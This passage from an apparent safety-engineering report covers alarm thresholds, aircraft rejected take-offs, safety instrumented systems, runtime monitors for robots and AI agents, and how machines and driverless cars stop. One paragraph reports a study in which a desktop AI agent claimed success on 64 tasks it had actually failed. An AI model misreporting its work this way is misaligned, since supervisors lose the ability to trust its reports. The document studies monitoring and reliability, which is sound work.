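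A modest increase in delay can make false alarms much rarer. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states that the average time between false alarms is at least e*ᵇ* readings. The delay is only about *b*/*K*, where *K* measures how different the two distributions are. For the reactor, *K* is 0.5. At one reading a second, a delay of about 14 seconds goes with a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Doubling the delay to 28 seconds increases the time between false alarms to about 12 days. Xie and colleagues report proofs that a slightly modified CUSUM achieves the shortest worst-case delay for any given rate of false alarms, so no method can do much better.

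*b* must be low enough for the alarm to come while a shutdown still works. If a shutdown works only in the first 20 seconds of a runaway, *b* can be at most about 10, which allows a false alarm roughly every six hours. At that setting the delay would average 20 seconds, so some alarms would come too late. A careful designer would choose a lower *b* and accept more false alarms, or fit a less noisy thermometer. Halving the noise makes *K* four times as large and cuts the delay to a quarter.

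In its basic form, CUSUM requires the designer to know what the readings will look like after the change, so it can't be used for hazards nobody foresaw. It also doesn't account for how much harm each second of delay does. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) argues that the threshold should depend on the damage an undetected attack would cause in computer systems that control physical equipment. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, would also consider the workload of the people who review the alarms.

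### The rejected take-off

On every take-off, airline pilots follow a rule that sets the last moment for stopping. They can reject the take-off and brake until the aircraft reaches a certain speed, after which too little runway remains to stop.

That speed is V1. Under the US legal definition, in the eCFR's *Abbreviations and symbols*, V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action, such as braking, to stop within the available distance. It is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue after an engine failure and still reach the required height by the end of the take-off distance.

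The FAA's *Takeoff Safety*, a guide for pilots that grew out of an industry effort led by Boeing, explains how engineers calculate it:

1. They assume that an engine fails at least one second before V1, which gives the pilot time to recognise the failure.
2. They work out how heavy the aircraft can be and still stop on the runway. A higher V1 leaves less room to brake, so the aircraft must be lighter.
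3. They work out how heavy it can be and still climb to 35 feet by the end of the runway with one engine out. A higher V1 means it has more speed when the engine fails, so it can be heavier.
4. The two limits meet at one speed, where the permitted weight is greatest. Crews typically receive this "balanced" V1 from charts or the onboard computer.

The FAA objects to V1 being commonly called "decision speed", because a pilot who starts deciding at V1 will act too late. A heavy jet near V1 covers 200 to 300 feet a second, so hesitating for one or two seconds uses up several hundred feet of runway.

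Few faults justify stopping at high speed. Training slides from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, list eight reasons to stop at low speed, including a burst tyre, an unusual noise and a system failure. At high speed, the only two reasons are an engine failure or fire, and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. After V1, only the second justifies a stop. Both *S* and *r* rise with speed because a fast stop can end off the runway, while *q* stays high for most faults because the aircraft can fly with them. Near V1, *r* therefore exceeds 1 − *q* for nearly every fault that doesn't leave the aircraft unable to fly.

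The FAA guide estimates that crews rejected 143,000 of the 430 million take-offs by Western-built jets up to the end of 2003, or one in 3,000. Of these, 97 ended in overrun accidents or serious incidents, and the accidents killed more than 400 people. More than three-quarters of rejected take-offs began at 80 knots or less and almost never caused an accident. About 2% began above 120 knots, and these fast stops led to most of the overruns. Of the 97 aircraft, 55% began to stop after V1, more than three-quarters had full engine power available, and about 52% could have continued and landed safely.

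These figures don't measure how many lives fast stops have saved, because a stop that prevents a crash isn't recorded as an accident. Public records also rarely include take-offs that succeeded despite a fault. But the guide reports finding virtually no airline flights in which the crew decided to continue and the aircraft then proved unable to fly. If continuing were often fatal, such crashes would be hard to miss.

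Training has changed the pattern less than hoped. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010) covers 135 accidents and serious incidents in which the crew began to stop after V1. The rate of these events fell by 25% after the training material came out in 1993, though better engines and tyres may explain some of the drop. The share of stops that were wrong in hindsight fell only from 51% to 44%.

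The crews had reasons for stopping. At Frankfurt, a burst tyre caused a loud bang and the worst vibration the captain had ever felt, which convinced him that the aircraft could not fly safely. Van Es also cites an airline's simulator study in which 35% of pilots took more than two seconds to act after the first call about an engine failure. In 11% of the later accidents, the crew decided to stop before V1 but began to do so only after it.

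Some of the difficulty comes from how airlines word the rule. Flight Safety Foundation contrasts an instruction to stop for an engine fire warning below 80 knots, which a pilot can apply almost at once, with one to stop if the aircraft is "unsafe or unable to fly", which takes time to judge. Pilots still need the vague instruction. In 2017 the crew of an MD-83 found after V1 that the nose would not lift, because part of the tail had jammed. They stopped, and although the aircraft ran off the runway, everyone survived. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* cites the accident as proof that a stop after V1 can be right.

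### Where the model is weak

Engineers know how a jet performs after an engine failure because they test it. For many other hazards, *p* and *q* are little better than guesses. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* quotes a specialist who once needed the probability that pilots would respond wrongly to a particular failure. The FAA pilots he asked gave very different answers, so he used 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. A different choice could have changed the result greatly.

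The threshold is still useful in such cases because it doesn't require an exact *p*. If the threshold is 6% and every plausible estimate lies between 10% and 40%, the system should stop. The decision is harder when the range straddles the threshold. Dai and colleagues favour designing for the worst case within a credible range, which for the reactor is always the highest credible *p*. If the range runs from 1% to 30%, intervening could lead to a loss of 122 and stopping to a loss of at most 50, so the reactor should stop. But a designer who extends the range to 100% will stop at every alarm, whatever the evidence. The choice of range then determines the decision, so it needs as much scrutiny as a point estimate.

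The model also treats a loss of 1,000 that a company can repair in a month the same as a permanent loss of 1,000. A designer can raise *H* when the harm is permanent. Raising it to 10,000 lowers the reactor's threshold from 6% to 0.6%. If *H* is infinite, the threshold is zero, and the model no longer distinguishes a strong alarm from a faint one. Stopping can also be irreversible, as it was for the burning Channel Tunnel trains that lost power soon after they halted. Stopping doesn't always leave more options open than continuing, so the designer has to compare the two.

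The model also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Passengers on the 737 MAX did not choose to rely on a pilot's reaction time, and a US House committee concluded that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety", according to Good Morning America. The problem gets worse when the decision-maker escapes most of the harm. Suppose the reactor's owner bears all the losses from stopping and intervening but only a tenth of the losses from an explosion. The owner's threshold is then 60% instead of 6%. A regulator who is blamed for explosions but not for shortages has the opposite bias.

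One remedy is to give some harms extra weight. Djulbegovic and colleagues do this for patients who may need blood thinners, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. A patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot has a treatment threshold twice as high as one who considers them equally bad. But for a public hazard, the weights are a political choice, and stopping and continuing can often both harm bystanders. A person whose ambulance is stuck behind a stalled robotaxi did not choose that risk either. The designer should at least list the harms of each option by who bears them before adding them up.

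### The precautionary stop

A precautionary rule would have the system stop at the first credible sign of serious harm, without waiting for proof. The best argument for it is that operators usually know the consequences of a stop, because they have stopped before, but may never have seen the worst outcome of continuing. They can generally restart after a needless stop. The people who estimate *q* often have a stake in keeping the system running, so their errors may tend to favor continuing, which is the more harmful mistake. Even a few months of needlessly grounding the 737 MAX would have done far less harm than the crash that killed 157 people.

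The model already includes much of this. A large *H*, a small *S* and a doubtful *q* each lower the threshold, so a system with those values should stop on slight evidence.

Stopping carries risk too. If *S* includes deaths, as it does for a ventilator, a rule against taking chances with people's lives forbids both stopping and the alternative, so it gives no guidance. A low threshold also produces more false stops, each of which incurs *S* again.

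I find the reply convincing against precaution as a universal rule, but it leaves a good deal of room for precaution as a default.

The system should stop first and investigate afterwards if the designer has checked that the stopped state is safe, little is lost by stopping, and the hazard is poorly understood. If stopping can itself kill people, the designer has to compare the dangers of stopping and continuing in advance, as aviation has done. A crew that hears a strange noise during takeoff should brake if the plane is moving at 60 knots, but at 150 knots, past V1, it should normally take off and deal with the problem in the air.

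## Set the trigger and limit false stops

After a designer chooses a threshold for stopping, equipment has to measure the hazard and act on it. That equipment can fail to act on a real hazard, or it can stop a system when nothing is wrong. Reducing one of these errors often increases the other. Engineers in the chemical and oil industries have formulas for both, and much of their reasoning also applies to the newer monitors on robots and AI agents.

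### How a safety instrumented system works

As a storage tank fills with petrol, a control system reads the level and adjusts the inlet valve. If the valve sticks open or the gauge jams, the control system can't prevent an overflow and may cause one. Operators of hazardous plants therefore add a safety instrumented system, whose only function is to stop the process when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers call this automatic stop a trip.

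The system has three parts. A sensor measures the level, a logic solver (a small computer or a relay circuit) compares the reading with the limit, and a final element, here a shutdown valve, cuts off the flow. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* uses a tank like this one as an example and gives the safety system its own sensor, logic and valve, separate from the control system's. If the two systems shared a gauge, a jammed gauge would both create the hazard and disable the protection. The American chemical engineers' definition, which Operations Engineer quotes, extends the separation to support systems, which would include the power supply.

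The Buncefield oil depot in England had both layers on the night of 10 December 2005, while Tank 912 was filling with petrol. *Buncefield*, the accident report by the regulators' Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, describes a gauge employees used to monitor the filling and an independent high-level switch meant to shut operations down. The gauge stuck and the switch did not work, so petrol overflowed. The vapour exploded early the next morning, injuring more than 40 people.

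### Failure on demand and spurious trips

Two numbers measure how well a safety system works. The probability of failure on demand is the average probability that the system can't respond when a hazard occurs. The spurious trip rate is how often the system trips when no hazard is present.

Failure on demand comes mostly from hidden faults. A level sensor frozen at a normal reading looks just like a working sensor when the level is normal. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure and look for it with a proof test, a periodic check in which a technician simulates the hazard and sees whether the system responds.

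Take a single sensor with a dangerous undetected failure rate, *λ*, of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 114 years. Technicians test it once a year, so the test interval, *τ*, is 8,760 hours. The chance that it fails between two tests is *λτ*, or 0.00876. The failure can come at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half of the interval. The probability of failure on demand is therefore:

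*λτ*/2 = 4.4 × 10⁻³

This is about 1 in 230, or about 38 hours in an average year when the sensor is out of action without anyone knowing.

The same sensor can fail the other way, by reporting a high level in a half-empty tank. If its spurious failure rate, *s*, is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, it causes a false trip about every 23 years.

### Voting

Designers can improve on these figures by fitting more sensors and setting a rule for how many must agree to trip the plant. They write the rule as "*M* out of *N*", shortened to *M*oo*N*. A single sensor is 1oo1. With 1oo2, either of two sensors can trip the plant. With 2oo3, any two of three can.

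Some failures affect all the sensors at once, for example when a technician miscalibrates the whole set or a shared cable breaks. Engineers account for these common-cause failures with a factor *β*, the share of failures that affect every sensor. Here *β* is 10%.

With 1oo2, the protection fails only if both sensors are dead. The chance that two independent sensors have both failed by time *t* is about (*λt*)², which averages (*λτ*)²/3 over the test interval. Common-cause failures behave like those of a single sensor, so they add *βλτ*/2:

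*failure on demand (1oo2) = ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2*

But each sensor can also trip the plant by itself, so the spurious trip rate doubles to 2*s*.

With 2oo3, the protection fails if any two of the three sensors are dead. There are three such pairs, so the first term becomes three times as large:

*failure on demand (2oo3) = ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2*

A false trip now needs two sensors to be wrong together. One of the three fails at a rate of 3*s*, and one of the other two must then fail before technicians have repaired the first. If a repair takes *m* hours, the probability of that is 2*sm*. Multiplying the two and adding common-cause failures gives:

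*spurious trip rate (2oo3) = 6((1 − β)s)²m + βs*

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, derives the spurious trip formulas in this way for any number of sensors. With a 24-hour repair, the results are:

| Arrangement | Average time between false trips | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 23 years | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 1oo2 | 11 years | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2oo3 | 227 years | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

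Adding a second sensor makes failure on demand almost ten times less likely but doubles the frequency of false trips. The reason to pay for a third sensor is that voting among the three makes false trips 20 times rarer than with two, while raising the probability of failure on demand by only 9%. Requiring two sensors to agree would also avoid false trips, but then one dead sensor would disable the protection, and the probability of failure on demand would be about 8.8 × 10⁻³, twice that of a single sensor.

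Common causes account for about 87% of the 2oo3 system's failures on demand and more than 99% of its false trips. Without them, the formula would give one false trip in about 32,000 years. A fourth identical sensor would therefore achieve little. The money is better spent on making the sensors less alike, for instance by giving each one a different measuring principle or a separate power supply, or by having a different person calibrate each one.

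The 10% is an assumption, and a shaky one for false trips. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, point out that the standard checklist for estimating *β* covers dangerous failures, which may have different shared causes from false trips. For example, a jammed actuator can stop a valve from closing but can't make it close too early. They also count a common-cause failure of both 1oo2 sensors as one trip instead of two, which raises the table's figure from 11 years to 12.

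The table covers only the sensors, so the designer adds the figures for the logic and the final element to get the total for the whole system. If the three voting sensors operate a single valve that is no more reliable than one sensor, the total is at least 4.9 × 10⁻³, which removes most of the benefit of voting.

The formulas also cover only equipment faults. A working flame detector can mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, or react to a real flame from a welder's torch. Lundteigen and Rausand call these events false demands and add them as a separate term. Voting gives little protection against them, because three identical detectors facing the same window will all detect the same sunlight.

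### Why false trips make a plant less safe

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes a failure that causes a spurious trip as a "safe failure" because the trip puts the plant in its safe state. Spurious trips can still be dangerous in several ways.

People stop trusting a system that often trips for no reason. Ye warns that operators may then bypass it, temporarily or for good, and it can't respond to a real hazard while bypassed. In the cost model for stopping, a false trip therefore means lost production, a restart, and a greater chance that the next real trip won't work.

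After every trip, staff also have to intervene by hand to restart the system, and they can make mistakes. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list hazards during restoration and stress on components among the consequences of false trips. Some false trips are themselves dangerous, such as an airbag inflating while someone is driving.

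A large plant can have 50 sensor pairs like the one in the table. If each pair causes a false trip every 11 years, together they would cause more than four a year. Fifty 2oo3 groups would cause one about every four and a half years. IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. Ye finds that engineers often neglect this because they are preoccupied with failure on demand.

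### Learned controllers in unfamiliar conditions

A level switch needs only one measurement and one limit. Many robots, driverless cars and software agents have controllers that learned their behaviour from examples, and often no single measurement shows that such a controller is about to go wrong. The system can instead stop whenever the controller's confidence score drops too low, but that score is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where the system most needs a trigger.

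*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) explains why, using the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs. The program learned only the features that separate the two animals, so it may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence if the aeroplane shares some features typical of cats. Its score measures how much better "cat" fits than "dog", and that score can be high even when the picture shows neither.

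Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from the training data. Li and colleagues tested the usual methods on 14 image-recognition models. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the methods also passed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Methods that examine a model's internal features instead of its confidence can also fail. In one test, the researchers used the features of a model trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks to pick out pictures of dogs. The method's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

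Another common idea is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Li and colleagues object that with enough training data the models will agree, even about inputs unlike any in that data. Larger models do better, but the improvement is slow.

AI agents have a similar weakness when they report on their own work. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks, such as editing documents and changing settings. Although its average score of 82.9 was above the human reference of 72.4, the agent failed to complete 71 tasks. It claimed success at the end of 64 of those and never declared that it had failed. A supervisor who relied on the agent's reports would have missed about nine in ten failures.

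### Monitors outside the controller

A runtime monitor is a program that tracks a controller's behaviour during operation and raises an alarm when that behaviour departs from normal. It does for a learned controller roughly what the independent switch was meant to do for the petrol tank.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built a monitor for a humanoid robot. It learned from simulations what the robot's joint and motion readings look like in normal operation, and how much each reading usually varies. Fifty times a second, it compares the real readings with that model. It raises an alarm if any single reading is far outside its usual variation, if the readings as a whole have drifted, or if a reading breaks a fixed limit. Because any one of these checks can trigger the alarm, the design resembles 1oo3 voting and is also prone to false alarms. In simulation, adding the fixed limits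 caused extra false alarms and slightly lowered the monitor's score.

The researchers set the monitor's thresholds using three one-minute runs on the real robot, then tested it in 78 more. In 63 of these they introduced a problem, such as a push, a collision, an extra load or a motor failure. The monitor detected 56 of the problems and raised one false alarm in the 15 normal runs. The best older method they tried detected 18 and raised two false alarms.

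That is strong evidence about detection but much weaker evidence about false alarms. With one false alarm in 15 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. The robot also had an easier problem than the image models, because its joints can move in far fewer ways than photographs can differ, which leaves a model of normal movement less to cover.

A monitor can perform worse in conditions it wasn't trained on. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained several monitors on three of six simulated robot-arm tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits. The AUROCs of two monitors fell from 0.904 and 0.874 on the tasks they were trained on to 0.634 and 0.661 on new tasks.

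The score of the team's own monitor barely changed, from 0.909 to 0.900. The monitor uses the controller's internal activity to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind schedule. This may transfer well because most tasks have a beginning and an end, regardless of the objects involved. But the alarms often came late. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor had caught 19% of failures by the middle of the run and 64% by the end. On a real arm pouring coffee beans, where a spill is hard to see, it did worse than chance.

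Thresholds can also go out of date. Kumar and colleagues built an external monitor for their desktop agent that applied the cumulative-sum method of quickest change detection to signs such as repeated actions and phrases like "not working". It caught 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of the successful runs. When they gave the agent a stronger planning model but kept the same threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests on simulated robots, where the false-alarm rate rose from 8–9% to 19–37% when several conditions changed together.

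### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with good test results can produce mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare. Imagine a warehouse robot that carries out 10,000 operations, five of which involve a real hazard. Its monitor detects 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe operations.

| | Operations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 5 | about 5 |
| No hazard | 9,995 | about 100 |
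| Total | 10,000 | about 105 |

Only about 5 of the 105 alarms are real, so any given alarm has a 4.5% chance of being real. The monitor is still informative, since that is 90 times the 0.05% chance of a hazard before the alarm, but 4.5% may be too low to justify a stop. The shutdown threshold for the chemical reactor with the weaker cooling was 6%, so an alarm like this would justify turning up the cooling but not shutting the reactor down.

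Even if the monitor caught every hazard, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%, while reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.7% of safe operations would raise it above 6%. For half of all alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one in 2,100 safe operations.

Published figures can obscure this because researchers often test on data with many failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a test set in which 144 of 165 agent runs had failed, so 97–99% of the detector's alarms were correct. At one setting, the detector caught 63% of failures and raised false alarms in 10% of good runs. At those rates, a quarter of its alarms would be correct if only 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed. Buyers should ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately,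 then use them with the failure rate in their own operation to calculate the share of alarms that would be correct.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to an alarm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated this number for simulated robot arms that abandon the attempt and start again after an alarm. The calculation assumed that a reset counts ten times as heavily as a typical successful attempt.

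In one of their set-ups, 13.7% of attempts failed, each by running out of time after 220 steps. A monitor that checked whether the arm was still making progress caught 88% of these failures, on average at step 133. Each catch saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot threw away an attempt that would have succeeded and had to begin again. The monitor therefore needed about 14 correct alarms to make up for one false one. To break even, it could raise false alarms in no more than 1.01% of successful attempts, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that spotted every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of no more than about 3% to break even.

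None of the monitors tested beat doing nothing in the two main set-ups, though one did in some of the harder conditions, where failures were more common. The calculation counts only the time a failure wastes, not injury or damage. If a failed attempt could crush someone's hand, many more false alarms would be acceptable. Even so, a monitor can separate good runs from bad ones quite well and still make matters worse if its alarms trigger a time-consuming response.

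### Practical rules

Designers can start with two alarm levels. The lower one alerts a person or triggers a minor, reversible action, such as slowing down, and the higher one trips the system. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that measures how much a software agent repeats itself. At a strict setting, the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures but raised no false alarms in the test, which suits an automatic reset. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, which suits an alert to an operator. The share of correct alarms would be lower where failures are rarer. The lower level also needs a limit on how many alarms it produces, because an operator who sees 20 false alarms for every real one will start to ignore them. Process plants have alarm-management standards, including BS EN 62682 and EEMUA 191. *Operator Response within Instrumented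 Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists both as relevant documents.

Where time allows, the higher level should require independent evidence. If the warehouse robot had a second monitor with the same accuracy and unrelated errors, and stopped only when both raised an alarm, about 4.5 of the five hazards would still cause a stop. False stops would fall from 100 to one, and 82% of stops would be justified. If both monitors used the same camera and the second repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 50 false stops would remain, and only 8% of stops would be justified. As with the voting sensors, most of the benefit depends on how much the two monitors have in common. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) raises the same concern about using one AI agent to monitor another, since both may have the same weaknesses. A simple physical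 measurement, such as motor current or a contact switch, may be a better second check than another learned model.

Proof tests should run on a schedule and cover the whole chain from sensor to final element. In the voting example, testing every six months instead of every year would slightly more than halve the 2oo3 sensors' probability of failure on demand. For a learned monitor, a comparable test is to play back recorded failures and inject known faults, regularly and after every change to the controller. The team should also remeasure the false-alarm rate each time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, it needs about 6,000 normal runs without a false alarm. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* notes that its five calibration runs on real robots were too few to set even a 10% threshold.

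A test can also leave the protection disabled. Technicians tested switches like the one at Buncefield by raising a lever to simulate a high level. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warns that they must then return the lever to its correct position and secure it with a special padlock, or the switch may not work in normal use. At Buncefield nobody had fitted the padlock. The supplier had not explained its importance to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator, according to Human Factors 101. A proof test should therefore end with a check that the equipment is back in its working state, preferably by someone other than the tester.

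Staff sometimes have good reasons to bypass a safety system, for example to replace a sensor while the plant is running. But one day without protection in a year adds 24/8,760, or 2.7 × 10⁻³, to the average probability of failure on demand, which is more than five times the figure for the 2oo3 sensors. Bypassing only the faulty sensor avoids most of this increase. Staff should log each bypass with the reason, the approver's name, the substitute protection and an expiry time. When the bypass expires, they should restore the protection, stop the process or obtain a new approval. Buncefield's operators had let tanks run for months without a working high-level switch, according to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body.

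## Choose how to stop

Once a trip has fired, the machine can stop in several ways. It can cut power at once, brake before cutting power, or stop with its motors still powered. A vehicle can stop where it is or drive to a better place first. A poor choice can injure people even when stopping was the right decision.

### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. wenglor's *Stop Category* explains which categories an emergency stop may use.

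| Category | How the machine stops | State afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Shutdown | Yes |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then lose power | Shutdown | Yes |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep their power | Hold | No |

Category 0 is the simplest, because a relay can cut the power without any software, but it is often not the quickest. A heavy saw blade may spin for a minute after it loses power, while a motor working as a brake can stop it in seconds. ABB's IRC5 robot controller, described in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, offers categories 0 and 1. The default is category 1, in which the motors brake the arm and lose power after about one second. The American standard NFPA 79 has the same three categories, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* also treats an emergency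 stop as category 1.

The ban on category 2 makes sense for an ordinary machine, because as long as the motors have power, a software fault can start them while someone is reaching inside. An emergency stop is also only a backup to guards and light curtains, which are supposed to provide most of the protection. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure".

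### Loads that drop when the power goes off

Many machines have a motor that raises and lowers a heavy part. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, the brake inside that motor is usually all that holds the part up at a standstill. Wear or oil can weaken the brake until the part sinks or falls. A category 0 stop puts the whole load on this brake at once, and a weak brake, like a stuck level switch, may show no signs beforehand.

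A working brake still needs time to grip. If it takes 0.2 seconds, a freely falling load drops about 20 cm and reaches about 2 metres per second before the brake holds it. In a category 1 stop, the brake can close while the motor still holds the load. Designers can also add a counterweight or a second brake, and have the controller test the brake regularly by driving the motor against it.

Keeping the power on is not always enough. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot can reasonably hold its position in free space, but perhaps not while pressing hard on something. An arm that freezes while pinning someone against a wall keeps them pinned. A robot pouring a liquid has to tilt the container back before it stops, or the liquid keeps flowing. For tasks like these, the designer has to work out a short movement for the robot to make before stopping at each stage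 of the job.

### Robots that fall over

A category 0 stop makes a two-legged robot fall over. Current humanoids weigh 66 kg on average, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering body IEEE. Manufacturers told Mint, for its article *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, that they knew of no serious injury so far, but some models now approach 90 kg.

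*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) describes a safety system built around a humanoid that picks up small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. If a person breaks a light curtain on the open side, a safety controller signals the robot by radio, and the robot stops and stays standing. In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machines, two heavy-duty relays perform the last step by cutting the power. Their dangerous failure rate is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 79,000 years. The humanoid relies on its balancing program for that step instead. The program runs on a computer with no safety rating, and nobody has established the program's failure rate.

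The robot also takes longer to stop than the electronics take to react. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the halt alone. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one in mid-step generally has to put its foot down first, and braking too hard can topple it. Their worst case for the whole response is about 1.1 seconds. The standard formula for placing a light curtain assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain has to be at least 1.8 metres from the danger. That distance is longer than the shorter side of the cell, and it doesn't allow for a robot that is walking towards the person. If the halt always took 0.3 seconds, the curtain could be 0.7 metres from the danger.

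They also cut the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot ended up standing every time. Twelve successes in a row are encouraging, but the true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

It isn't clear which category such a stop belongs to. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1. But the robot needs power to stay standing after it halts, and a stop that keeps the power on is category 2, which isn't allowed for emergency stops. A robot that sat or knelt down before its power went off would fit category 1 better.

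### When a robot can no longer stop standing up

A robot that is running or turning sharply may be unable to stop without falling, whatever controller it uses. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) call the states from which a robot can still stop safely the "safe-stoppable envelope". To find its edge, they simulate the stopping routine from states that a real robot has passed through and record whether the robot reaches a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. They then train a neural network on the results. Most states are easy to stop from, so the method runs extra simulations where the network makes its largest errors. In operation, the network can trigger a stop while one is still possible, setting a last moment for stopping much as V1 does for an aircraft.

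A person can still press the button after that moment. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that chooses between an upright stop and a softened fall, in which its joints resist movement but it no longer tries to balance. The robot attempts the upright stop only if two separate estimates have both been favourable over the last few readings. One is the probability that the stop will succeed, and the other is how close the robot is to falling, judged from its height, tilt and speed.

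The stopping routine worked in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated episodes that began from recorded human movements. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 metres per second, and its limit lay somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second. That is a good argument for limiting speed wherever people are nearby.

The choice between stopping and falling involves the same trade-off as any safety trip. Of the upright stops that the rule approved, 99.78% succeeded, and it approved only 3.89% of the stops that were going to fail. If both figures cover the same 179,650 episodes, about 250 of the roughly 113,000 stops it approved failed, and it rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. Each of those rejections means an unnecessary deliberate fall. Whether these falls are acceptable depends on what is next to the robot.

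Some manufacturers design their robots to avoid the problem. Mint describes an 80 kg model from Neura Robotics that tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate puts its robots on wheels with the battery in the base.

### Standards for balancing robots

The existing standards don't fit balancing robots. Prather and Keller point out that most of them prohibit stops that introduce new hazards, but a moving humanoid may have to take a step or swing its arms to avoid falling. They also doubt that failures per hour is the right measure, because a robot can lose its balance even when every component is working. According to the proposal BSI published for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around.

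The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was approved as a project in May 2025, with publication planned for about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. By June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, so it will not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home.

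A separate international standard for testing how well legged robots move has already come out, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026). It measures performance but not safety on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Until 2028, a factory that buys a humanoid will have to define its own safe stop or keep people out of the robot's reach.

### How a driverless car stops

A car stays upright when it loses power, so the harder question is where it should stop. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) divides the manoeuvres into stops in the traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. A lane stop can be a straight stop (type 1), in which the car brakes without following the lane, or an in-lane stop (type 2), in which it also steers to stay between the lines. The standard gives requirements and tests for both types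 of lane stop but leaves the requirements for shoulder stops to a later part.

A straight stop is a last resort because it can take a car out of its lane on a bend. A car travelling at 50 km/h and slowing by 4 metres per second every second needs 24 metres to stop. If the road bends with a radius of 100 metres and the car goes straight on, it ends up 2.9 metres to the side of its proper path, in the next lane or on the pavement.

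The car chooses the type of manoeuvre that best reduces the risk, given its own condition and the traffic, and can switch to another type partway through. It aims to stop as safely as it can rather than as fast as possible, and may break traffic rules to do so. Its collision-avoidance system keeps working throughout. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the car cannot return to normal driving by itself. ISO does not specify what should trigger the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the causes.

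The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) recommends that a car leave the lane and park if it can still steer, brake, drive and sense its surroundings. It should stop in its path if it physically can't leave the lane, for example because of a broken axle or a flooded road. Slow traffic can also keep it from the roadside until its reserve battery runs out, so the car must keep enough power and control for a controlled stop throughout the attempt to park, and whatever holds it still afterwards must not depend on power. The consortium left others to decide when a car should give up trying to park and stop where it is.

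### The Cruise crash

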